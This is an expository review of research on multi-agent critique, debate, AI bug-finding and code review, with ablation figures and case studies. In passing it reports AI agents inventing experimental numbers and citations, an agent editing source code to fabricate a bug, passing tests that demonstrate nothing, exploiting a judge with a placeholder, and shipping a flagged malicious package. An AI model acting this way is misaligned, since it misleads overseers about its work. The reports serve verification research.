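Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the list arrived after the agents had settled on their solutions. The prompts support this, because at the final stage each agent had to extract the answer from its previous response without modifying the text. An agent that follows this instruction can't use the verifier's list. The list could still affect the vote, but only if the agents had arrived at different answers. But nobody tested the same verifier earlier in the discussion. The warning was present from the start, but its wording and purpose were also different, so its success doesn't show that timing was the problem.

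The list may also have been the wrong kind of criticism, because the verifier had to include every claim from outside the question, true or false. For the street lamps, it would list the lamp count, the tariff and the burning hours, since the council's question contains none of them, even though only the burning hours are wrong. An agent that doubts all three equally could abandon a correct figure as easily as the wrong one. This would explain why so many answers changed without any improvement, but confirming it would require checking the listed claims one by one.

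### Removing critics from a research system

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. Two panels of three agents each criticise the work. Before the experiments, an Innovator proposes bold hypotheses, a Pragmatist judges whether they are feasible and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses. After the experiments, an Optimist points out strong findings, a Skeptic questions the statistics and a Methodologist checks whether others could reproduce the results. A further agent merges each panel's views.

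The system also has an external check on the paper's numbers. During the experiments, software records every measured value in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change. A program then rejects the finished paper if its abstract, experiments or results section contains a number that isn't in the registry.

Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version three times on ten machine-learning topics, keeping the best paper for each topic. Papers received a quality score from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance.

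| Version | Topics completed | Average quality | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 |
| Without the debate panels | 10 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Without automatic repair of failed experiments | 6 | 4.83 | 1 |
| Without lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 |
| Without the number check | 10 | 5.48 | 5 |
| Without the panels or automatic repair | 4 | 3.47 | 0 |

Removing the panels lowered quality by 1.37 points, more than removing any other single component. Liu and colleagues report that a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.003). Acceptances also fell from three to one, but this means little with only ten topics. Besides criticising, the panels propose hypotheses and bring in three perspectives, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in quality comes from losing their objections.

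Nobody tested other uses of the panels' computation. Voting makes no sense for whole papers, but the system could write several and keep the best. On the same ten topics, the full system averaged 4.03 in single runs and 5.62 when the best of three runs was kept. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the two settings directly, and taking the highest of three scores partly selects for luck. Still, the gap of about 1.6 points is larger than the effect of the panels, so a comparison using equal computation could well give a different result.

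Removing the number check raised the number of accepted papers from three to five, but when Liu and colleagues inspected the five by hand, they found that three contained values no experiment had measured. That leaves two accepted papers without invented values, compared with three for the full system. This version still had the panels and a later stage in which several language models reviewed the draft, but neither kept the invented numbers out, whereas a simple comparison with the registry would have.

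This result also casts doubt on the quality scores. The benchmark uses a language model as judge, and if invented results can earn a passing score, a paper can score well by being persuasive. The panels may have made the papers sounder or only more convincing. To find out, human experts would have to grade the papers without knowing which version produced each one.

The number check can also miss problems. In one run, the system compared eight ways of testing a model on small samples, and the measured bias was exactly zero for all eight. The zeros passed the check because they were real logged values, but identical results can't support a comparison. The Skeptic and the Methodologist were supposed to question such results, yet the run still produced a paper that looked complete. In another run, a person told the system to check whether the eight methods gave different results, and the comparison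 then worked.

### Critics that make a system more cautious

*An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) reports a smaller ablation of a system that identifies a speaker's emotions in a short video. Separate agents analyze the picture, the voice and the words, another agent merges their observations, and a critic can request one revision.

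On 480 test clips, removing the critic lowered the F1 score from 61.2 to 60.7. Precision, the share of the system's emotion labels that were correct, fell from 64.5% to 61.5%. Recall, the share of the correct labels that the system found, rose from 58.3% to 59.9%. So the critic seems to have removed some right labels along with wrong ones. The half-point difference in F1 is equivalent to getting two or three more clips right, which could easily be chance.

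Removing a set of rule-based checks lowered the score slightly more, by 0.9 points. These checks are programs that confirm, for example, that a cited video frame contains a face or that a reported pitch matches the recording. They do a different job from the critic, so the result doesn't show that they are more useful. The critic reviews every answer before the system submits it. According to the paper, the programs examine only answers already known to be wrong, to work out which agent's prompt needs rewriting. They therefore need an answer key, which no system has in ordinary use.

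The largest loss, 3.0 points, came from removing another check against known answers, which tested each rewritten prompt on separate examples before it was adopted.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) show more clearly that extra caution can have drawbacks. They built a panel of agents to judge whether a model's research idea matched the central method of a published paper, and used the verdicts to train the model. They tested several panels on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. All the agents were copies of gpt-oss-120b.

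The original panel had a moderator, an analyst who broke each idea into its components, a critic who attacked the analyst's reasoning, and an evaluator who gave the verdict. Without the critic, 89.7% of the panel's acceptances were correct, and it accepted 32.2% of the good ideas. With an extra analyst and an extra critic, 92.4% of the acceptances were correct, but the panel accepted only 20.0% of the good ideas.

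The published scores imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were good. On that estimate, the panel without a critic accepted an average of about 18 good ideas and two bad ones, while the panel with two critics accepted about 11 good ideas and one bad one. The larger panel therefore accepted about one fewer bad idea but also about seven fewer good ones. It also had one more analyst than the original panel, so the critics may not account for the whole difference.

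Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the use. Salimi and colleagues care most about false acceptances, because a model in training learns to exploit them. In one case, the model wrote a placeholder instead of an idea, and the judge, which could see the published abstract, filled in the missing idea and accepted it. When a system merges findings into an answer, rejecting good ideas can matter just as much.

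The panel that Salimi and colleagues chose had no critic, only an evaluator and two analysts who challenged each other. All its acceptances were correct, and it accepted 30% of the good ideas, beating the panel with two critics on both measures. But the perfect record covers only about 17 acceptances per run. Salimi and colleagues also compared more than 50 prompts and many panels on the same 177 ideas, and the best of so many candidates usually scores higher on the ideas used to select it than it would on new ones.

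### When criticism overturns correct judgements

Critics can also make a system worse by changing judgements that were right. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models decide whether responses by GPT-4 contained an error. They compared three kinds of debate:

- **Opposing sides:** one model must argue that the response contains an error and the other that it doesn't, and a judge decides.
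- **Consensus:** the models revise their verdicts with the aim of agreeing.
- **Collaboration:** each model adds evidence that the other missed, concedes correct points and supports its claims with exact quotations, and a judge decides.

The table shows the average F2, a variant of F1 that weights the catch rate more heavily than precision. GPT-4o mini was also the judge.

| Method | GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 |
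|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Simple vote | 81.5 | 79.2 |
| Opposing sides | 56.4 | 24.9 |
| Consensus | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| Collaboration | 86.3 | 82.1 |

Seeking consensus helped when the two models were about equally good and hurt when one was much weaker. Over ten runs, GPT-4o mini scored 81.0 alone, 82.1 with Llama (77.3 alone) and 76.9 with Mistral Small (62.4 alone). Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model often gave up a correct verdict to reach agreement, and that how the pairs settled their disagreements depended little on which model was right. A strong author could lose correct answers in the same way if it has to agree with a weaker critic.

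The order in which agents speak can matter more than the quality of their arguments. In the debates with one misled agent, Becker and colleagues looked at cases where another agent disagreed with it. When the misled agent spoke last in each round, others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of these cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 0% to 17% when it spoke first. The misled agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it did more damage because it disagreed more often and sometimes because it spoke last.

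Having two models argue opposing sides produced by far the worst results. The published scores for the fact-checking task imply that GPT-4o mini alone caught 88% of the flawed responses and DeepSeek-R1 alone caught 81%. After the two had debated from opposing sides, GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, caught only 19%. Chen and colleagues found that debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, and that the judge often believed them.

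### A critic ordered always to disagree

Chen and colleagues explain the failure of opposing sides by how much a judge can learn from a message. Suppose a debater says "this step is wrong". The judge should compare how likely the debater is to say this if the step really is wrong with how likely it is if the step is right. The weight of the message as evidence is the logarithm of the ratio:

weight = log [P(message | error) / P(message | no error)]

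If a debater would send the same message in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0, so a perfect judge learns nothing from it. An imperfect judge may do worse, because it may favor whichever debater sounds more certain. A critic that must always disagree has the same problem. The fact that it objects gives the author no information, so an objection is useful only if somebody can check it.

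If the author treats every objection alike, the net-gain formula gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose 30 of 100 chains are wrong and the repair and damage rates are the same as before. A critic that objects to all 100 chains then leads to 15 repairs and 17.5 spoilt correct chains, a net loss of 2.5 instead of the original gain of 5.5.

The theoretical argument describes the worst case, which debates don't always reach. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which models argued more persuasively for correct answers than for wrong ones. But Chen and colleagues' own results with two small models on school word problems come close to the worst case. Qwen2.5-7B alone solved 90% to 91% of the problems. In a debate with opposing sides, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B solved 88% with a budget of four model calls, 47% with eight and 56% with sixteen. The longer debates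 must have turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that newer models barely changed their positions when another model was told to oppose them. Pairs drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling discussed 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. In 300 cases, Qian secretly told one model to argue against the main conclusion of the other's last message, then compared the other model's reply with its reply in the original discussion.

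The order to object cut the share of replies that strongly agreed with the other model's message from 50% to 6%, and raised the share that leaned towards disagreement from 26% to 76%. But the models changed their chosen answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the order. One model, Qwen, rated its earlier reasoning somewhat lower after the forced objection but kept its answer.

These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models were right to keep their positions. But it does show that the amount of disagreement in a transcript is a poor measure of what a critic achieves. A designer who reads pages of strong objections might assume the answer was seriously tested, when the objections hardly affected it.

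Several differences between the two studies could explain why forced disagreement did much damage in one and little in the other. Qian used newer models and questions of opinion. Each of his models also decided its own answer, whereas Chen's debaters had to persuade a judge. If this last difference matters most, a critic told to disagree is most dangerous when a separate agent chooses between the critic and the author, as a synthesizing agent often does. No experiment has yet isolated the effect of having a separate agent choose.

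In Qian's ordinary discussions, a model that strongly agreed with another model's objection switched answers in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the pairing, though each figure is based on 20 cases or fewer. In one example, the other model pointed out how people normally read the survey question, which the first model had overlooked. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of ordering them to disagree, but hasn't tested this.

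### Debate and voting at equal cost

Chen and colleagues also compared debate with voting over repeated samples, which most of these experiments don't do. The collaborative debate between GPT-4o mini and Llama, which used about 14,700 tokens per response, detected errors better than a vote over 14 samples from either model. It also beat a vote that mixed both models and used up to 28 calls, which levelled off at an F2 of about 82. So a well-designed exchange can improve error detection more than additional samples do.

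The choice of F2 as the score probably helped the collaborative debate. On the fact-checking task, the published scores imply that the debate caught 94% of the flawed responses, compared with 88% for GPT-4o mini alone, but that only 63% of its findings were correct, compared with 66%. F2 heavily rewards catching more errors, even at the expense of more false alarms. If 60% of the responses were flawed, a program that flagged every response would have an F2 score of 88, higher than any method in the table.

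The advantage mostly disappeared when the task was to solve problems rather than find errors. With sixteen calls each, the collaborative debate between the two small models solved 90.6% of the school word problems, and repeated sampling from Qwen alone solved 90.8%. On the 30 problems of a harder mathematics contest, the debate solved six and Qwen alone four, but with four or eight calls, the debate solved three and Qwen four.

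Qian reviews several evaluations in which debate didn't reliably beat a single well-prompted model or repeated independent sampling. In one that gave each method the same budget, which method did better depended on the size of that budget.

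## Reports from bug finding and code review

In software, running a test or asking a program's maintainers can often settle whether a reviewer was right. Maintainers badly need good review because language models produce many plausible reports of defects that don't exist. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, mentions that the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

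In bug finding, the reviewer checks a claim that a defect exists, so accepting an invented defect is a false acceptance and rejecting a real one is a false alarm. In code review, the reviewer checks the code itself and makes the claims about defects.

### How Refute-or-Promote works

Agarwal spent 31 days looking for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the official standard for the C++ programming language. At least three "hunter" agents search different parts of a target, each starting from different material, such as past defects or recently changed code. Before reporting a candidate defect, a hunter must explain why it might not be a real problem. The candidate then goes through four stages.

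| Stage | Agents that argue the defect is real | Agents that try to refute it | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | Two, which receive only the claim | None |
| B | Two, one of them without the earlier discussion | Three: one with the full discussion, one with only the claim, and a stronger model with a partial summary | None |
| C | None | Agents that challenge the claimed severity | A test on running software |
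| D | None | At least one model from another family, with a short summary and a place to start reading | None |

The agents in the third column are told to refute the claim rather than weigh both sides or reach agreement. A candidate passes stage A only if the other agent makes a plausible case for it and neither refuting agent can refute it by pointing to the code. Withholding the supporting agent's reasoning is meant to prevent anchoring. The challenges to severity in stage C lowered the score in eight of nine measured cases.

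An agent moves candidates between stages, and a person reviews the ones that survive. A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test can go on to stage D with a warning, but nobody may report it to the maintainers until a test succeeds.

### What the pipeline rejected

The hunters produced about 171 security candidates, and the review rejected about 135 of them, or 79%. Agarwal estimates that stage A rejected 63% and stage B rejected 42% of those left. Those two rates already account for all 135 rejections, but the outside critic in stage D supposedly rejected about five more, so the stage figures are rough. Agarwal assigned the rejections to stages after the fact, without a second person checking, and some campaigns added new candidates partway through.

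In two later campaigns that followed the finished procedure more closely, the review rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%. The high rejection rate persisted, but that does not show the rejections were correct, because a reviewer that rejected four fifths of candidates at random would have a similar rate.

The results that outsiders confirmed are better evidence. They include four CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of security flaws) and eight security-related fixes that maintainers merged without a CVE. That is well short of the roughly 36 candidates the pipeline accepted, and some of the other fixes were still awaiting a decision, so the share of accepted candidates that were correct is unknown. In the C++ standard, where there is no program to run, about 20 of 23 candidates were confirmed, nearly all of them editorial errors.

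Agarwal worked alone, chose the targets and changed the procedure as the campaigns went on. He never removed one component to measure its effect, so his results don't show how much the orders to refute, the restricted context, the outside critic and the test each contributed. He also didn't measure how many defects the system missed. Humans were involved in finding every defect.

### Ten reviewers with the same false assumption

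The first campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used more than 80 agents and took place before tests were compulsory. One candidate was a supposed flaw that would let an attacker learn about encrypted messages from differences in how the software responded to altered ones. All ten dedicated reviewers, including one running on a stronger model, confirmed it.

They all assumed that if a message passed a certain formatting check, the software must have recovered the correct key. That holds for the original message, but an attacker's altered messages can pass the check even when the software recovers a wrong key. A later check then fails, and the response looks the same as if the formatting had been bad.

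A separate agent with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so the difference the attack needed wasn't there. Agarwal then made testing compulsory. He partly blames a habit carried over from the work on the C++ standard, where agents can only reason from the text. With OpenSSL, they could have run the code from the start.

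### A real defect that every reviewer rejected

The reviewers made the opposite mistake with lcms2, a library that manages colours in images. They unanimously rejected a candidate bug and recommended against reporting it. They had concluded that only a file of at least 174 megabytes could trigger it, and they saw no plausible way for such a file to reach the software.

The candidate survived only because a human overrode the reviewers, who had treated the smallest trigger they knew of as the smallest possible one. An agent with the different task of searching for other inputs that could trigger the defect found one smaller than five kilobytes. The defect later received a CVE.

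Agarwal acknowledges that the pipeline has several ways to stop a false candidate but relies on a person to rescue a real one that was rejected. He suggests instructing a fresh agent to confirm the defect after a unanimous rejection, but he hasn't tested this. Nobody knows how many of the other rejected candidates were real. Retesting a random sample of them would give at least a rough estimate.

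### How much unanimity is worth

Agarwal concludes that unanimity shouldn't raise confidence by itself. That seems slightly too strong, because agreement can still rule out mistakes that reviewers make independently, though not mistakes they all share.

Suppose 20 of 100 candidate bugs are real, and every reviewer accepts all 20. The reviewers also all accept 4 of the 80 false candidates because they share a false assumption. Each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of accepting each of the other 76.

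| Number of reviewers, all accepting | Real candidates accepted | False candidates accepted, on average | Share of accepted candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 26.8 | 43% |
| 3 | 20 | 6.1 | 77% |
| 10 | 20 | 4.0 | 83% |
| 100 | 20 | 4.0 | 83% |

Going from one reviewer to three helps a lot, but going from ten to 100 does nothing. How much extra reviewers can help is limited by how often reviewers make the same error, and even models from different developers can do this fairly often. A test that exposes the four shared errors would help more than any number of extra reviewers. The same applies to unanimous rejections, as with lcms2.

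We can't work out the real ceiling from these campaigns. Agarwal documents three cases in which agents all agreed on a wrong finding, but doesn't report how many unanimous verdicts were right. Failures are also more memorable than correct unanimous verdicts.

One dissenting reviewer can be more useful than several who agree, if somebody can check the objection. In wolfSSL, another encryption library, three agents read the same specification and all got the order of some bytes wrong. A stronger model from the same family, with a fresh context, noticed the mistake, so catching it didn't require a model from another family.

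Assigning an agent to audit the reviewer doesn't guarantee real disagreement. When *Adversarial Review* tested its procedure on a code-review benchmark, agents in the basic version reached false consensus, agreeing without enough evidence. With extra written constraints, the procedure had the highest F1 of the methods tested. On a separate programming benchmark, it also beat a larger system with six agents.

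### What the outside critic found

The clearest evidence for using an outside critic comes from libfuse, software that lets ordinary programs provide file systems. Reviewers from the Claude family had approved 19 proposed fixes, and OpenAI's Codex then found errors in three of them. Codex also found three bugs that both the Claude reviewers and additional Claude agents missed.

With only 19 fixes, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 40%. The count includes only errors that Codex noticed, so some of the other 16 fixes may also have been wrong. Codex may simply have been the better reviewer, a confound in most comparisons between model families, and it also reviewed later and with less context.

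In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on its tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes a similar design. A second agent tries to disprove each security finding and can't submit findings of its own. Cloudflare found this much more effective than telling one agent to be careful, but gives no figures. The second agent had a different prompt, a different model and a narrower job, any of which could explain the improvement.

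### When the test itself is wrong

A test is a good external check only if it tests the right thing. One of Agarwal's wolfSSL tests was supposed to detect information leaking from the library, but it detected a value that the test itself had computed, which looked like confirmation of a defect. He then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour and not the test's own side effects.

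Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how an agent may edit the source code to make its attack work, then report the bug it created. The agent may also write a test that passes but doesn't demonstrate a bug, such as one showing that a function designed to run commands does run them.

Cloudflare uses several checks against this. Before filing a finding, the agent must state who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses. Its test must run on the original code. An ordinary program confirms that the cited files exist before another agent tries to disprove the finding. For a proposed fix, the relevant test should fail before the change and pass after it. A person still reviews the fix, because it can repair one bug and break something else.

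The company treats a finding without a working test as fake. This should remove many false findings, but it could also remove real defects that are hard to reproduce. Agents asked for missing equipment 25,472 times across 128 code repositories. One agent needed a machine running a particular operating system to finish confirming a defect. Until someone supplies that machine, a failed attempt to write a test is weak evidence that the defect doesn't exist.

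Cloudflare declines to give a rate of missed bugs, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase. Instead it checks whether repeated runs find new bugs, and they do. A single run of an early version found about half the bugs that several runs found together. That run therefore probably caught no more than half of all the bugs, since even the combined runs must have missed some.

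### Multi-agent code review in companies

Companies also use teams of agents to review ordinary code changes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven specialist reviewers for areas such as security, performance, code quality and documentation. A coordinator merges duplicate findings, drops those it classes as speculative or wrong, and decides whether to approve the change. When unsure, it can read the source code itself.

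Small changes get fewer reviewers. The coordinator runs on a stronger model than the specialists because it has to judge all their findings. The review depends heavily on the coordinator, since a correct finding that it drops never reaches the developer.

From March 10 to April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes and reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. A breakdown by specialist covers 145,207 of these findings. About 5% were critical, 40% were warnings and 55% were suggestions. Cloudflare states that the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in the breakdown nearly 9% of the code quality reviewer's findings were critical.

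The low number of findings is deliberate. Each specialist has a list of things not to report, and the security reviewer must ignore theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. This should prevent many false alarms. But the lcms2 defect also seemed to need unlikely conditions until an agent found a smaller trigger, so such a rule could also suppress real defects.

Cloudflare lists some blind spots. The reviewers often don't know why the developers designed a system a certain way. They can notice that a change affects other programs but can't confirm that all those programs have been updated. They also struggle with bugs that appear only when events happen in a particular order. These blind spots resemble the omitted installation cost or the wrong tariff, where the evidence lies partly outside the text.

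*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes an Anthropic system with the same broad structure. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the candidates to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its proposed code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

The system commented on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines and found an average of 7.5 issues. For changes with fewer than 50 lines, it commented on 31% and found an average of 0.5. A review typically cost $15 to $25 and took about 20 minutes. At Cloudflare, the average cost was $1.19 and the median time was under four minutes. The companies report different outcomes on different code, so we can't tell how much better, if at all, the more expensive reviews are.

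### What acceptance figures measure

Neither company reports what share of findings developers accepted. Anthropic's closest figure is that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. How well this figure reflects accuracy depends on how many findings the engineers rated.

In the public version, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic counts the clicks after the developers merge the change. If the internal figure comes from similar buttons, findings that developers didn't rate may be counted as ones they agreed with. For example, if developers rated 50 of 1,000 findings and marked 9 as wrong, that would be 0.9% of all findings but 18% of the rated ones.

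Cloudflare reports that developers used an emergency override on 288 changes, or 0.6%, but this rate doesn't measure false alarms. The system approves most changes that have only minor problems, so developers usually have nothing to override. If it had blocked 5% of changes, for example, 288 overrides would be about 12% of the blocks. Developers can also use the override for an urgent fix before the review has started, and those overrides don't show whether they would have agreed with the review.

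Studies of other automated reviewers give rates, though not specifically for multi-agent ones. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the manufacturer Beko in which 73.8% of automated comments were resolved. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate of about 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written best practices.

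Developers can resolve a review comment without fixing the defect, either by closing the discussion without changing the code or by making a change that doesn't solve the problem. In Cloudflare's system, the reviewer treats a finding as resolved if a developer replies "won't fix". Developers may also accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than disputing it.

Even a perfect measure of acceptance would cover only what the reviewer reported. Suppose a reviewer reports ten defects and nine are real. The catch rate is 75% if the code contains 12 real defects, but 10% if it contains 90. Precision is 90% in both cases, and developers would see the same ten comments.

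Developers notice missed defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, lists missed important issues first among the problems with AI review, ahead of wordy comments and feedback that is wrong because the reviewer lacked relevant code. But developers can only report missed defects that someone eventually found.

### What failure logs show about verification

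Logs of complete runs can show what happens when review is missing or poor. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Most ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

Six experts studied about 150 logs and developed a list of failure types. Three annotators then labelled 15 of the logs independently, in three rounds of five, and refined the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection using the final list of 14 failure types.

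Verification problems made up 23.5% of the failures. Incorrect checks accounted for 9.1% of all failures and missing or incomplete checks for 8.2%, a combined 17.3%. The remaining 6.2% were runs that ended too early. Another 44% of failures came from the design of the system, such as repeated steps or ignored requirements, and 32% came from poor coordination between agents.

These are shares of labelled failures, not of failed tasks. One run can contain several failures, and verification problems also appeared in runs that succeeded. Removing every verification problem therefore wouldn't necessarily make 23.5% of the failed tasks succeed.

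The labels contain errors too. o1 found 77% of the failures that human annotators had marked, and the annotators had also marked 83% of the failures that o1 marked. o1 may be particularly weak at spotting bad verification, since it could miss the same mistakes when reading the log that the system's verifier missed.

Many verifiers did only superficial checks even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. One system, ChatDev, wrote a chess program and confirmed that it compiled, but didn't check it against the rules of chess. The program had errors when it ran.

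Cemri and colleagues then changed ChatDev so that work continued until an agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review comment. The number of programming tasks completed successfully rose from 8 of 32 (25%) to 13 (40.6%). This is promising, but the sample is small and the new version also had more chances to revise its code.

In a second experiment, on 200 mathematics problems, a separate verifier didn't clearly beat a better prompt. With GPT-4o, a team that included a verifier raised accuracy from 84.3% to 88.8%, but a better prompt with a section on verification raised it to 89.0% without adding an agent. With GPT-4, the better prompt raised accuracy from 84.8% to 89.8%, while the team with a verifier reached 85.5%, a gain that could be due to chance.

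A later study, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), suggests that newer models still don't check one another's facts unless forced to. It covered more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had private information and worked for a different person or organisation. Some agents shared a goal, while others had conflicting interests, such as a buyer and a seller.

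The researchers used automated tags and repeated reading of the logs to identify 20 types of failure, then checked the most important labels against records of what the agents had done. They found no case where an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source on its own initiative, though agents sometimes redid calculations. In one run, the lead agent accepted another agent's quotations from four news outlets as confirmation without opening any of the sources.

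The automated tags may have missed some checks, and Shekkizhar and colleagues don't estimate how common each failure is. The agents also weren't red-team agents told to refute a claim. The result is a reason to build fact-checking into the system, but it doesn't show that an assigned reviewer would fail to check facts.

Noticing a problem wasn't always enough either. An agent shopping for a customer saw that a warehouse list showed units available, which contradicted the seller's claim of an 18-day wait for new stock, yet it gave up on the purchase. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The warning was only a message, and nothing in the system made the release agent obey it.

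## Reviews of research and proofs judged by experts

Many objections can't be tested by running a program, the way a suspected bug can. No quick test can settle whether a charity's estimate overlooks an important risk, or whether a conference should accept a paper. Experts have to judge these objections, which is slow, and they don't always agree.

### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell researches global health programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the ones it finds most cost-effective. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial from May to September 2025 in which language models criticised this research. The trial covered six areas: water chlorination, treatment of acute malnutrition, syphilis screening, malaria vaccines, preventive malaria drugs and bed nets.

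First, ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature on a programme and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages. GiveWell's staff gave a model this summary, GiveWell's own report and internal documents such as transcripts of calls with experts. They prompted the model to think of 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how much each would change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and submit the best 15. The prompt also included questions meant to provoke less obvious ideas, such as why someone from the target community might expect the programme to fail. GiveWell's researchers then picked out the criticisms worth investigating. The process took about 75 minutes of staff time per area.

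About 15% of the criticisms were useful, meaning worth looking into but not necessarily correct. By December 2025, the staff's informal impression was that newer models had raised the share to around 30%, but they hadn't repeated the test.

GiveWell's staff list 17 issues worth pursuing across the six areas, out of at least 100 criticisms. Only six were new to them. The 11 they had already thought of are still some evidence that the models can find real weaknesses, because a GiveWell researcher confirmed that these 11 appeared neither in the documents the models received nor in GiveWell's public writing on those topics.

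One of the new issues concerned GiveWell's estimate of the effect of malnutrition treatment. Programmes weigh children at admission, when they are at their worst, and again at discharge. Because children's weight fluctuates, some would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agrees that this probably inflates its estimate, although the estimate also leaves out some benefits of treatment.

Another concerned false positives in syphilis tests. Suppose 2% of pregnant women in a district have syphilis and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, the test correctly flags at most 20 and wrongly flags 49, so most of the women treated don't have the disease. GiveWell had not explicitly modelled how the proportion of treated women who don't have the disease depends on the share of women infected.

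Both criticisms are about omissions in the analysis, the type of flaw that reviewers missed most often in the planted-error experiments. The literature summary probably helped because it gave the model something to compare with GiveWell's report, much as the transcript did for the reviewers of medical notes.

This would also explain why, according to the same researcher, the method worked best on programmes with a rich published literature that GiveWell had studied less, such as syphilis screening. It added little on bed nets, which GiveWell had already studied thoroughly, or on malaria vaccines, which have less published research. The counts of new issues fit this only loosely, with two for syphilis and one each for bed nets and vaccines. But the models also found syphilis studies that GiveWell didn't know about, and GiveWell's later search found more that the models had missed.

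### Invented evidence, lost context and baseless numbers

The models often produced false details, even in support of reasonable concerns. One criticism was that free chlorine dispensers might reduce local officials' incentive to invest in piped water. The model cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024, but it couldn't substantiate the claim when GiveWell's staff asked, and a quick search found no such groups. GiveWell still considers the concern plausible and plans to investigate it. Discarding every criticism with a false citation would have excluded this one, so it seems better to check the evidence and the concern separately.

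The models also lost track of what GiveWell does, and might, for example, criticise a data source that GiveWell's calculations don't use. They estimated the effects of the problems they raised, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, without a sound basis. GiveWell suspects this is because the models couldn't work properly with its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets, which span many sheets.

Asking for more citations at the start made the criticisms worse, so the researchers asked for sources in follow-up questions about the criticisms they found credible. The models did not help filter their own output.

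GiveWell didn't report a catch rate or compare the 75 minutes with the same time spent by a researcher reading the literature. The closest it came to a check was on preventive malaria drugs, where a human team spent several weeks looking for problems at the same time. The models raised some of the same concerns as the team about how the programmes monitor their results.

### Would several agents do better?

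In *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*, a developer outside GiveWell blamed these faults on the design, in which one model received everything and produced its criticisms in a single pass. To demonstrate this, he built a pipeline with six stages:

1. A decomposer splits the research into separate threads.
2. An investigator examines each thread, with a note on which data and adjustments GiveWell already uses and what not to re-examine.
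3. A verifier checks every citation and factual claim.
4. A quantifier runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much each criticism could change the result.
5. A pair of agents argues over the remaining criticisms.
6. A synthesizer writes the report.

Each main fault has a stage designed to remove it. The quantifier is probably the most useful addition because it replaces a guess with a calculation, although it can't show whether the criticism is right.

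The developer tested the pipeline on water chlorination for about $30. Of 31 criticisms, 30 passed the verifier and 28 (90%) also survived the argument between agents. He compares this 90% with GiveWell's 15% to 30%, but GiveWell's figure is the share of criticisms that its researchers found useful, while his is the share that his own agents let through. He acknowledges that his filters may be too permissive.

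GiveWell's single prompt also contained a filter, which kept about 15 of 20 to 30 ideas, and the researchers still found most of those it kept unhelpful. They might find many of the 28 unhelpful too.

The test also can't separate the effect of the pipeline's design from the effect of the model. A commenter pointed out that the new pipeline seems to use Claude, whereas GiveWell's baseline came from ChatGPT. If GiveWell is right that newer models roughly doubled the share of useful criticisms, the model was at least part of the baseline's problem. The pipeline could also draw on GiveWell's published AI output, which already contained one of the pipeline's four most important findings, that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine.

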